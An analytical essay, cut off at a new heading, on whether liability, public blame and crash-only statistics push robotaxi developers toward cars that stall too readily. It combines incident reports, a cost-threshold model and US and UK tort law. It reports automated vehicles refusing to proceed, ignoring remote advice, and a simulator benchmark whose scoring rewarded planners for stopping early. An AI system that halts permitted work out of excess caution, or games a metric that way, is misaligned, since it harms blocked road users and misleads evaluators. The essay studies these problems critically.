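# Do blame, liability and crash statistics make driverless cars too ready to stop?

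## What happens when a driverless car stops and does not move on

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all of the driving, with nobody on board ready to take over. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). By the end of November it had 4,488 cars, the number covered by a recall of its whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Amazon's Zoox and Tesla run smaller services. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that once competed with Waymo in San Francisco, gave up robotaxis at the end of 2024.

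A driverless car sometimes stops because it meets a situation it cannot handle, such as a flooded street or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Most of these stops are short, but some last many minutes, and the car may be standing in a traffic lane or across a junction the whole time. A stall is a stop that traffic does not require and that the car does not end by itself within a reasonable time. For example, a robotaxi that stops at a red light has probably stalled if it is still there well after the light turns green.

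One explanation for stalls is that developers build cars that stop too readily because crashes bring lawsuits, penalties and bad statistics, while a stalled car does its operator little harm. Whether that is right depends partly on what happens in the car when it stops.

### One uncertain moment, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi comes to roadworks where the cones are in an odd pattern. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a driverless car's driving system. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. Prediction software estimates where the moving ones will go. Planning software then computes a path that avoids the objects and obeys traffic law, and a control system turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer systems merge several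 of these stages, but the sequence is a fair guide to what can go wrong.

Detection, prediction and planning each come with a measure of confidence. At the roadworks, the car may detect every cone correctly but still have no good estimate of which lane they close. Confidence in the plan falls and the car slows. If the uncertainty remains, it may stop. Fortune (2025), drawing on self-driving safety specialist Philip Koopman, reported that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure.

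Meanwhile the system can send a question to remote assistance staff, who answer it or suggest a path without driving the vehicle. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of cones closing a lane. An agent looks at live camera images and a three-dimensional picture of what the car detects, rewinds them if necessary, and confirms which lane is closed. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a whole path.

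A driverless vehicle need not follow a remote agent's suggestion. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo described the same arrangement and said its agents answer within seconds on average. It added that its system resolves the large majority of its questions before an agent responds and sends some when it could confidently proceed anyway, so a request for help is weak evidence that a car has stalled.

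About 70 Waymo agents were on duty worldwide at any time that February, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough if requests for help are brief and spread out. If all the cars in a district send requests at once, a queue forms, as it did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff step in, so outsiders can't easily judge how much spare capacity there is on an ordinary day.

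A stopped car may find its own way out or resume after remote guidance. Otherwise, someone has to go to it and restart it, drive it away or tow it. Waymo's agents cannot normally drive a car remotely. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but at the time of its letter to Senator Markey it had used the tool only in training. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

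After the power cut, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that remote agents may have been sending advice and the cars rejecting all of it. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so that freeing one meant moving another first. Making the cars follow advice more readily is not a simple fix, because the advice can be wrong. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Markey's office used the case to question the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

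### The minimal risk condition

"Minimal risk condition" is the engineering term for the state a car should end up in when it cannot safely go on. The term comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering body SAE defines the vocabulary of automated driving. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats the core of SAE's definition, that a person or the system brings the vehicle to this condition "to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not be completed.

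The definition does not specify where the car stops. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the typical case as a stop ideally out of traffic but sometimes in an active lane. ISO (2024), the international standards body, likewise divides the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. So a car that stops in the middle lane of a busy street may still have reached a minimal risk condition.

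This rests on an assumption, stated explicitly by Tandon and colleagues, that less motion means less risk. The assumption is often correct. If a sensor has failed, or heavy weather has degraded the sensors' view, a car stopped on an empty shoulder endangers far fewer people than a moving one. But the assumption holds only if other road users can adapt to a stationary vehicle. If the car stops in a live lane, the drivers behind have to brake or swerve. At a junction, it can hold up several streams of traffic. If it blocks the exit of a fire station, it may harm someone a mile away who is waiting for a fire engine and whom its sensors cannot detect. The definition leaves out that harm because it mentions only the risk of a crash.

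Smith identified this problem well before the power cut. In a 2022 post for the Center for Internet and Society (CIS) at Stanford Law School, he proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best the vehicle can manage given all its faults, including those in the driving system. The expected condition is what a sound driving system ought to manage in that vehicle on that road. The two are the same if a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, because the car has to stop in its lane whoever or whatever is driving. They are also the same if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. They can differ if a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors and the system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best the system can do, even though the vehicle is otherwise sound and there is a shoulder to stop on. Smith counts that stop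 as a failure of the driving system.

He argued that the standard is meaningless without a minimum of this kind, because if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, every system always reaches it. Many robotaxi stalls resemble the deer case, except that no deer is involved. The car works, the road is passable, and a competent human would have driven on.

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox told the California commission that not every minimal risk condition indicates a problem. This is a fair point, since a car that pulls over to the kerb with a flat tyre has done well. The commission settled on a separate category, the "stoppage event", for cars that stay stopped for longer than a set time and cannot proceed without outside help.

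### What a stall can do to other people

The commission's list of things a stopped car may block is a long one. It includes travel lanes, bus stops, cycle lanes, crosswalks, kerb ramps for wheelchairs, junctions, fire stations and railway tracks. The harm takes several forms:

- Delay to other drivers. A woman sat for 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction before she called the police, Motor1 reported in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*.
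- Obstruction of public transport. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 of repeated unplanned stops that held up buses, light rail and streetcars, one of the cases that Tandon and colleagues collected.
- Slower emergency response. A Waymo obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, an incident that, in the view of Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), exposed the limits of remote supervision.
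- Secondary crashes. Drivers have swerved around robotaxis that stopped abruptly in a power cut, Tandon and colleagues note, and any such swerve can end in a collision that does not touch the stalled car.
- Danger to the car itself and anyone in it. In November 2026 a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego and then reversed through a lowered crossing gate to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*.
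- Stranded passengers. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, told of people stuck inside a Waymo in holiday traffic.
- Work for public employees. Police and firefighters who deal with stalled cars are, in Smith's phrase, "effectively subsidizing" the industry.

These incidents reached the news or a public hearing. They show that each kind of harm occurs but give very little evidence of how common it is. The emergency cases have the strongest official backing. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters.

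### Acts and omissions

Moral philosophers distinguish harm that someone does (commission) from harm that someone allows by not acting (omission). Most people think a driver who runs a man over behaves worse than one who sees a man lying hurt at the roadside and drives on. Psychologists call it omission bias when people judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to act, even though the harm is equal and the two cases differ in no other way.

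A robotaxi's stall is hard to classify as either an act or a failure to act. When the ambulance arrives, the car is only failing to get out of the way, but it drove into that lane because a company sent it there to earn a fare. A useful test is whether the victim would be better off if the party were gone. The injured man would be no better off without the driver who passed him, but if the robotaxi were gone, the ambulance would get through. On that test the stall is closer to an act, much as standing in a doorway is a way of keeping people out. Engineers also acted earlier, when they chose what the car would do when in doubt, and that choice lies behind both the collisions and the stalls.

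American law already punishes human drivers who impede emergency crews, with fines and even jail, as NHTSA reminded developers in its July letter. Whether the public judges a stopped driverless car the same way is an empirical question, and part of the case against the developers depends on the answer.

### The claim, and the simpler explanation

The design of a driverless car sets a stopping threshold, explicitly or not. The car stops when the estimated probability of a crash is above that threshold. A car with a threshold of one in 100,000 will stop more often than one with a threshold of one in 10,000. The argument that developers set the threshold too low has three steps.

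1. Liability and penalties. A crash produces an injured person who can sue, and it gives a regulator grounds to suspend a permit. A stall tends to spread small losses over many people, few of whom will ever see a lawyer.
2. Public blame. If omission bias extends to machines, a company loses more goodwill when its car hits someone than when its car stands still and someone comes to equal harm.
3. Crash-based measures. These are safety figures built only from collisions. Waymo told Markey that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. An ambulance that arrives late does not change that number.

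Blame, liability and crash statistics could each lower the threshold for stopping without the other two, and each could turn out to have little effect. The claim can hold even if stalls also have consequences for developers. Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that California has decided to penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The claim depends on whether stalls have milder consequences for the developer than crashes do, relative to the harm each causes.

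There is good evidence that developers choose how cautious their cars are and can change it. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced its checks with remote staff at dark traffic signals "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and that it was now revising them to suit a larger fleet. This doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the motive, since an engineer who gave no thought to lawsuits but dreaded killing somebody might have made the same choice.

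The rival explanation is that the software cannot work out what to do. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations "they have no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). NHTSA called the trouble at emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a judgement about what the system is able to do. Tandon and colleagues add that rare scenes seldom appear in the data these systems learn from.

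The strongest evidence for this view comes from cars that moved when they should have stayed put. Waymo's November 2026 recalls concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and in its letter NHTSA complained of vehicles that drove straight into emergency scenes. A low stopping threshold does not explain them, but software that misreads a scene would produce both these errors and needless stops.

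Both explanations can be true of the same stall. Poor understanding of a scene makes the car uncertain, the threshold sets how much uncertainty will stop it, and the operator's spending on remote staff and retrieval crews affects how long it stays stopped. How much each contributes matters to anyone writing rules. A charge for every stall would give a developer who had set the threshold too low a reason to raise it. But if the car cannot tell an open lane from a closed one, the same charge might lead the developer to let it drive on anyway.

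## Working out when a developer gains by stopping

Suppose the robotaxi at the roadworks can only drive on or stop. If it drives on, it crashes with probability p, and a crash does harm H, counting all injuries and damage. If it stops, it delays other people, which does harm D. Transport agencies routinely put injuries and lost time on one scale. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites the US Department of Transportation's values at the time, which were $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel. At those rates one death equals about 700,000 hours of delay.

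On average, driving on costs society pH and stopping costs it D. The car should therefore stop when

p > D/H.

The developer faces different costs. Say it bears a share a of the harm from a crash, through damages, insurance and repairs, and a share b of the harm from a stall. A crash may also cost it an extra penalty R, such as a lost permit or bad publicity. Driving on then costs the developer p(aH + R) on average, and stopping costs it bD. If it minimises its own costs, its cars will stop when

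p > bD/(aH + R).

Economists often assume that companies respond to costs in this way. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019), for example, models a manufacturer that chooses how much to invest in precautions under a given liability rule.

Dividing the developer's threshold by society's gives

b / (a + R/H).

If this ratio is 1, the car stops exactly when it should. If it is 0.1, the car stops at a tenth of the risk that would justify stopping. If it is above 1, the car drives on in some cases where it ought to stop.

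A small b lowers the ratio, because the developer bears little of the harm its stalls do. If b were zero, the car would stop at the slightest doubt even with no extra penalty for crashes. A small a raises the ratio, because a developer that bears little of the harm from its crashes has less reason to avoid them. The last term, R/H, is the extra penalty relative to the harm. R is an average over all crashes, so a lost permit that costs $1 billion and follows one crash in a thousand adds $1 million to it. A fixed penalty distorts the choice more when the likely crash would scrape a bumper than when it would break a leg, because H is smaller.

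D cancels out of the ratio. A needless stop outside a fire station does far more harm than one in an empty side street, but that does not by itself change how far off the developer's threshold is, proportionally.

### An example with invented numbers

The values in this example are invented, except for the $13.30 value of an hour of a person's time. A crash does $1 million of harm, and a stall costs other people $100, roughly what 30 people lose in 15 minutes at that rate. The developer bears half the harm from a crash and a tenth of the harm from a stall, and each crash costs it a further $500,000.

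Society's threshold is $100 divided by $1 million, or 1 in 10,000. The developer's is $10 divided by $1 million, or 1 in 100,000. If a car has a 1 in 50,000 chance of crashing if it drives on, the expected harm is $20. Stopping would cost other people $100, so the car should drive on. But the developer expects to lose $20 if the car drives on and only $10 if it stops, so the car stops. This leaves the developer $10 better off and society as a whole $80 worse off.

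| Change to the example | b | R | Developer's threshold | Ratio to society's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | $500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Developer pays half the harm from stalls | 0.5 | $500,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Developer pays all the harm from stalls | 1 | $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| No extra penalty for crashes | 0.1 | $0 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| Extra penalty ten times as large | 0.1 | $5 million | 1 in 550,000 | 0.02 |

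A proportional change in b moves the threshold more than the same change in R. Doubling b doubles the threshold, whereas doubling R lowers it by a third here and could never halve it, because R is only part of what a crash costs the developer. Even removing the extra penalty R would leave the threshold five times too low. But R can vary far more than b. Unless someone fines the company for stalls, b cannot exceed 1, while a company that fears losing its permit may face an R many times larger than H. Finding out what courts and regulators actually charge requires evidence from outside the model.

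### Crashes caused by stopping, and the company's own losses

A stopped car is not perfectly safe, although we have assumed so far that it is. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider a stop in a motorway lane generally unsafe because of the difference in speed between the stopped car and the traffic. Moving off again can also be dangerous, since nearby drivers may expect the car to stay still. Hesitant driving may be risky too. SFist (2025), which had not seen the data, reported that David Margines of Waymo said assertive driving had made Waymo's cars safer and more predictable.

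Let q be the chance that stopping leads to a crash, and assume that such a crash is as harmful as any other. Stopping then benefits society when p > q + D/H. If the developer pays for these crashes as it does for others, its own threshold also rises by q. With q at 1 in 20,000, society's threshold in the example becomes about 1 in 6,700 and the developer's about 1 in 16,700. This reduces the distortion, because the ratio of the developer's threshold to society's rises from 0.1 to 0.4. But if the blame always falls on the driver who hits the stopped car from behind, the developer can ignore q and keep its threshold at 1 in 100,000. The distortion is then worse than if stopping carried no risk, with a ratio below 0.07.

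Stalls also cost the developer money directly. A stalled car earns no fares, and the company pays for remote staff and for a crew to fetch it. Call these private costs C. They are real costs, so society should count them as well, and the full cost of a stall becomes D + C. The developer bears bD + C of that, which makes its effective share

(bD + C) / (D + C).

This replaces b in the ratio. If C is $80 in the original example, the developer bears $90 out of $180, so its threshold is half of society's instead of a tenth.

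The distortion vanishes when the effective share equals a + R/H, and it reverses when the share is larger. With C at $80, a company that paid for only a quarter of the harm from its crashes and suffered no extra penalty would set its threshold at twice society's. City officials could have a similar effect. If each stall makes them a little less willing to let the company expand, which costs it $150 on average, a stall costs the company $240, a third more than the $180 it costs society as a whole.

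There is good evidence that developers respond when stalling hurts their own business. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo's Chris Ludwick said that making the cars "confidently assertive" was necessary to expand in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. One regular passenger had avoided Waymos for trips downtown and had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Bindley also reported that police pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. This evidence does not show whether Waymo's threshold for stopping is now too low, about right or too high.

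### Waiting for help

A car can also stop briefly and ask a remote agent, which is often the best choice. If a 15-minute stall costs $100, a 10-second wait costs about $1.10. With H at $1 million, that wait is worthwhile if the agent's answer lowers the chance of a crash by about one in a million. A 10-minute wait costs $67, so the answer would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 15,000. That reduction is two-thirds of the crash risk at which the car should stop anyway.

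The wait depends on how many other cars are requesting help. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. The formula uses the number of agents and the load on them (the rate of requests divided by the rate at which one agent can answer them) to calculate the probability that a caller has to wait. If, purely for illustration, each request occupied one of Waymo's 70 or so agents for a minute, about one car in 200 would have to wait at 50 requests a minute, and about one in seven at 60. Above 70, the queue would grow until demand fell. Ten minutes at 100 requests a minute would leave 300 cars waiting.

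Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently, and a power cut or a flood breaks that assumption. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote support centre whose work arrives in large batches. In the model, the number of agents needed grows in proportion to the batch size, so staffing for the average load is not enough. Goodall estimates that roughly 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, but that they could not drive the 147,000 vehicles on Boston's roads at one moment if all of them needed it at once. Smith suspected that poor sorting and assignment of requests can also create spiralling delays, longer than a staff shortage alone would cause.

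A developer therefore makes linked choices about when its cars should ask for help and how many agents to employ to answer them. Spare agents cost money every day but prevent large jams on only a few days. If the developer bears little of the harm from those jams, it has a reason to employ too few agents, even if its cars ask for help at the right moments.

### Where the threshold sits in the software

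Companies keep their driving software private, but published research shows how such a threshold can work. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) has an explicit one. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would create for every road user, multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm. From the paths that stay within a "maximum acceptable risk", it picks the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and mobility (reaching the destination quickly).

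If no path passes, the planner ignores comfort and mobility and minimises risk alone, so delay has no weight, as if b and C were both zero. Even when a path does pass, the mobility term covers only the car's own progress, not that of the people stuck behind it. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a vehicle has to accept some risk to avoid the "freezing robot problem", in which every path looks too dangerous and the vehicle doesn't move.

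*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a Google patent, gives an example in which a car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Changing lanes would raise the car's chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%, which adds 30 points to the score for moving. Seven possible bad outcomes reduce that score, each by its severity multiplied by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian, for instance, has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it subtracts 1 point. Together the seven subtract 8 points, leaving a score of 22. The car moves because the required score is 10. If the required score were 25, it would stay behind the truck. The list of bad outcomes includes missing a planned right turn, with a severity of 50, but not delay to other drivers. The numbers are only illustrations, and nothing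 in the patent shows that Google or Waymo ever used them.

In other planners, caution depends on several adjustable settings. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that drives more defensively as its safety parameter rises. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner whose weights a person can change by instruction, and one of the test instructions includes "Maintaining motion is not a priority."

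Excess caution can also appear without anyone choosing it. The planner in *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026) collided and left the road less often, but it sometimes made less progress than an older planner, mainly because it was too conservative at intersections. The crashes were simulated and no one could sue over them, so liability can't explain the result.

Researchers' scoring rules can also reward stopping. A public contest on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, multiplied the share of a route completed by a penalty factor that shrank with every infraction. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated that their model would score best on routes of about 10 km if it stopped after 1.18 km. When they made it stop after 1.5 km, its average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100, while the share of the route it completed fell from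 69% to 11%. They proposed a formula that removes the incentive. The contest later changed its formula to encourage full completion, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

Another benchmark, nuPlan, directly discourages stalling by giving a planner a score of zero if it covers less than a fifth of the expert driver's distance, according to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). But nuPlan does not penalise a planner when another road user hits its stopped car, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), so q carries no penalty. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows the same rule, except that any contact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user counts as the car's fault.

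Better software can improve safety and progress together, by making p smaller or by estimating it more accurately. It is hard to tell from traffic data how much room there is for this. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, scored partly automated cars in Washington on safety, efficiency and interaction with others. Only 43 recorded moments, 0.23% of the total, had no other moment that scored at least as well on all three and better on at least one. That small share is weak evidence of room for improvement, because about 50 moments in a dataset this size would pass the same test if the three scores were random and unrelated.

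### What would have to be measured

Testing the model on a real fleet would take estimates of these quantities:

- p, the system's estimate of crash risk just before each stop, with a check on whether such estimates are accurate.
- H, the average harm from crashes in the kinds of scene where cars stall. Many of these scenes are slow, so H may be well below the average for all crashes.
- D, the number of people each stall delays and for how long, with emergency vehicles counted separately.
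- q, the rate of crashes that stalls cause, including those that never touch the stalled car.
- a and b, the shares of each kind of harm that the developer ends up paying for.
- R, averaged over all crashes, including the many that draw no penalty.
- C, the lost fares and the cost of staff and retrieval, plus any goodwill lost with the city.
- The wait for remote assistance, on ordinary days and on the worst ones.

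No developer publishes its stopping threshold, but a developer could estimate its own by replaying stops in simulation with the car driving on instead. The stops that matter most are those that barely met the threshold. If driving on in those cases would have led to a crash once in 100,000 attempts, and D/H is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is too low.

Outsiders have to rely on changes over time. If a city starts fining a developer for stalls and the developer responds only by raising its threshold for stopping, stalls should fall and crashes should rise slightly. If both fall, the software has probably improved as well.

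## Checking what the law charges for a crash and for a stall

The model needs values for a and b, the shares of crash harm and stall harm that the developer pays for. Both depend largely on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by acting carelessly, and thereby caused harm of a kind that courts compensate.

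If a robotaxi hits a cyclist, most of a negligence claim is easy to establish. Everyone who uses a road owes ordinary care to the others on it. The cyclist can prove the collision and the broken leg, and can claim medical bills, lost wages and pain. The dispute is mostly about whether the robotaxi was driven carelessly. Damages can be large. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2011, a widow had sued a grocery company after her husband died in a collision with one of its trucks. The jury put her economic loss at about $480,000 and her other losses at $4.33 million.

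That truck was parked when the husband's pickup hit it, so the case is also a guide to how courts treat stopped vehicles.

### Whether a stall is an omission in law

A California appeals court noted in *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983) that the distinction between action and nonaction is "well rooted in the common law". Lawyers call harmful conduct misfeasance and a failure to help nonfeasance. A passer-by generally has no legal duty to help a drowning stranger. If a stalled robotaxi were like the passer-by, a claim against its operator would fail at the first step, which is to show that the operator owed a duty.

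Leggatt and Burrows (2024) explain in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* that British judges now prefer to distinguish between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. Police officers had gone to help after a car slid off a road on black ice. They put out a warning sign, swept up debris and left, taking the sign with them. Within half an hour another car skidded on the same ice, and two men died. The UK Supreme Court rejected a widow's claim because the officers had failed to remove the danger but had not created it or made it worse.

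In two earlier cases that Leggatt and Burrows discuss, the judges compared what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never turned up. A river authority took 178 days to mend a sea wall that it could have mended in 14. It owed nothing for the extra flooding, because the land would have flooded for just as long without the authority's work. A fire brigade that switched off a building's sprinklers did have to pay, because the fire then spread out of control.

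On that comparison, a stalled robotaxi has made matters worse, as in the earlier example of the blocked ambulance. California's courts reach a similar result by different reasoning. The truck driver in *Cabral* had parked beside an interstate to eat a snack, and his employer argued that it owed no duty to a motorist who lost control and left the road. The California Supreme Court refused to exempt stopped vehicles from the duty of ordinary care, since the truck was a "massive, if temporary, obstacle not previously there". American courts also generally expect someone who has created a physical danger, even innocently, to take reasonable care to remove it. That would cover a car that stopped for a good reason and then stayed there.

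The omission doctrine therefore gives developers little protection. If the law undercharges for stalls, the reason must lie in one of the later steps.

### When stopping is careless

Parking beside a freeway creates the same kind of risk whether the driver has a flat tyre or wants lunch. The court explained in *Cabral* that the justification differs, and a jury decides whether it was good enough. Many robotaxi stalls fall between these examples, because the car stopped neither for anyone's convenience nor because of a flat tyre. The operator would argue that a car should stop when its software is uncertain. The plaintiff could answer that the company sent the car into streets where such uncertainty was likely.

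The grocery company also warned that tired drivers who were not sure they had an emergency might keep going when they ought to stop. The court rejected this argument because drivers already owed ordinary care and the company was asking for an exemption. The worry has more force for robotaxis, because few truck drivers follow the case law, whereas a developer that loses a lawsuit over a stall can change every car in its fleet with one software update.

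Traffic law also depends on whether a stop was justified. California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers to stop in a way that blocks normal traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or to comply with the law. It also forbids them to enter a junction they cannot clear and requires them to pull over for emergency vehicles. These rules were written for human drivers, and California has only recently given police a way to cite the company instead. A violation can also help prove negligence in a civil case, if the plaintiff has suffered a loss that courts compensate.

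A victim can also sue over the car's design. In California a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If a robotaxi stopped in a fast lane when it could have reached the shoulder, and someone was hurt, Bryant Walker Smith's distinction between what a system can attain and what a sound system ought to attain would fit the claim well. But the plaintiff would probably need expert witnesses and access to the driving software, which would be worth the expense after a death but not after minor damage.

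The law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman have proposed a cheaper approach. Courts would treat the computer as a driver that owes the same care as a human, and the manufacturer would be liable for the computer's negligence. The jury would ask what a competent human driver would have done in the same situation, and wouldn't need to work out how the software reached its decision. Needless stopping could then count as negligence, as running a red light could.

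Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human benchmark, but for approving vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Learner drivers in Britain can fail their test for undue hesitation, so competence arguably includes moving off when it is safe. But the benchmark is about safety, and a car that blocks streets may still do well on it. The Act's requirement that a self-driving vehicle have an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions is more useful against stalls, because causing an unnecessary obstruction is an offence in Britain.

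A 2018 British Act requires insurers to compensate the victims of accidents that self-driving vehicles cause, but only for death, injury and damaged property. Neither the Act nor the American proposal gives victims a claim for ordinary delay.

### When another driver hits the stalled car

Courts in many American states presume that a driver who hits a stopped vehicle from behind was careless, since drivers are supposed to leave enough room to stop. The driver can rebut the presumption with a good explanation, which in some states may include a sudden and needless stop by the vehicle in front. Even then, the jury may divide the blame.

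In *Cabral* the jury assigned 90% of the fault to the dead man and 10% to the truck driver, so the man's widow received $475,298 of her roughly $4.8 million in losses. This is one verdict, and the truck was stopped 16 feet from the nearest traffic lane, where emergency parking was legal. A jury might assign a larger share of the fault for a robotaxi stopped in a live lane, which is a worse obstacle. The California Supreme Court also confirmed that someone who stops carelessly remains liable even if the driver who hits the stopped vehicle was careless too, because such collisions are among the main risks of stopping.

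In the earlier example, one stop in 20,000 led to a crash. The developer's threshold was 0.4 of society's if it paid for those crashes as it did for others, and below 0.07 if it paid nothing. If it pays a tenth as much as for other crashes, its threshold is 0.1 of society's. A split like the one in *Cabral* therefore removes most of the pressure that crashes caused by stalls would otherwise put on developers to stop less readily.

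### Why delay rarely leads to a claim

Most people held up by a stall lose only time or money. Lawyers call a financial loss "purely economic" if it does not result from injury or property damage, and someone who carelessly causes such a loss usually does not have to pay for it.

California's leading case concerns a gas leak that began near Los Angeles in 2015. About 15,000 people moved out, and local businesses lost much of their trade. Writing for a unanimous state supreme court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) rejected the businesses' claim, even assuming the gas company had been careless. The businesses wanted to represent everyone doing business within five miles of the leak. Cuéllar saw no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, or to exclude their suppliers and employees.

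One of the court's examples is very close to a stall, with a careless driver causing an accident that blocks a bridge or tunnel. The driver has to pay for injuries and damaged cars, but the court doubted that anyone else could recover money lost because the route was closed. Courts in West Virginia, Iowa and Massachusetts rejected such claims after real bridge accidents.

New York's highest court ruled the same way after part of an office tower collapsed in 1997 and closed more than a dozen blocks of Manhattan for weeks. *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc. v. Finlandia Center, Inc.* (Kaye, 2001) limited the owners' duty to people who had suffered injury or property damage. New Jersey is the main exception. Its supreme court let an airline sue over the 12-hour closure of its terminal after a railway fire, because the airline belonged to an identifiable group that the railway could expect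 to harm. A bus company whose route runs past a stalled robotaxi might try the same argument there, but courts elsewhere have avoided the New Jersey test.

The judges worry mainly about liability without limit. This is less convincing for a 15-minute stall than for a four-month gas leak, because traffic data can show roughly how many people were in the queue. The judges also argue that victims can insure themselves more cheaply than defendants can. That may be true of a shop that loses its customers, but hardly anyone insures against sitting in traffic. Still, the courts have been reluctant to make exceptions. Cuéllar cites a federal appeals court that could find no workable way to distinguish oil spills from tunnel accidents.

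Even if the rule changed, most of the losses would be too small to sue over. The woman in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos lost about $11 worth of time at $13.30 an hour, and the cheapest small-claims filing in California costs $30. A class action can pool small claims, but only if each claim is valid on its own. Passengers stuck inside a stalled car are in a better position because they have a contract with the operator, though its terms may restrict what they can claim.

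Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that everyone shares, and New York courts recognise that unlawfully obstructing a public street may qualify. But a private person can sue only for a "special injury", one different in kind from what the rest of the community suffered, and a longer delay is still the same kind of harm as a shorter one. Government bodies normally enforce public nuisance law instead, as New York courts explained in *Davies v S.A. Dunn & Co., LLC*, a case about a landfill.

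A city could therefore bring a case that its residents cannot. Cities do sue robotaxi companies when enough residents complain. Santa Monica and Waymo were in litigation by January 2026, though over noise at night rather than stalls (Ferris, 2026, *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo’s Santa Monica charging station*). State legislatures can also change the rules on economic loss. The gas-leak court suggested that California's legislature might be able to improve those rules in ways that judges could not, and Public Justice read this as an invitation to act in *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*.

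For ordinary delay, then, the part of b that comes from tort law is close to zero. This matters far more if stalls cost the operator almost nothing than if they are already expensive. In the earlier example, where each stall cost the operator $80 in lost fares and retrieval, the developer's threshold was half of society's, and cutting b from 0.1 to zero lowers it only to 0.44 of society's.

### When a stall delays an ambulance or a fire engine

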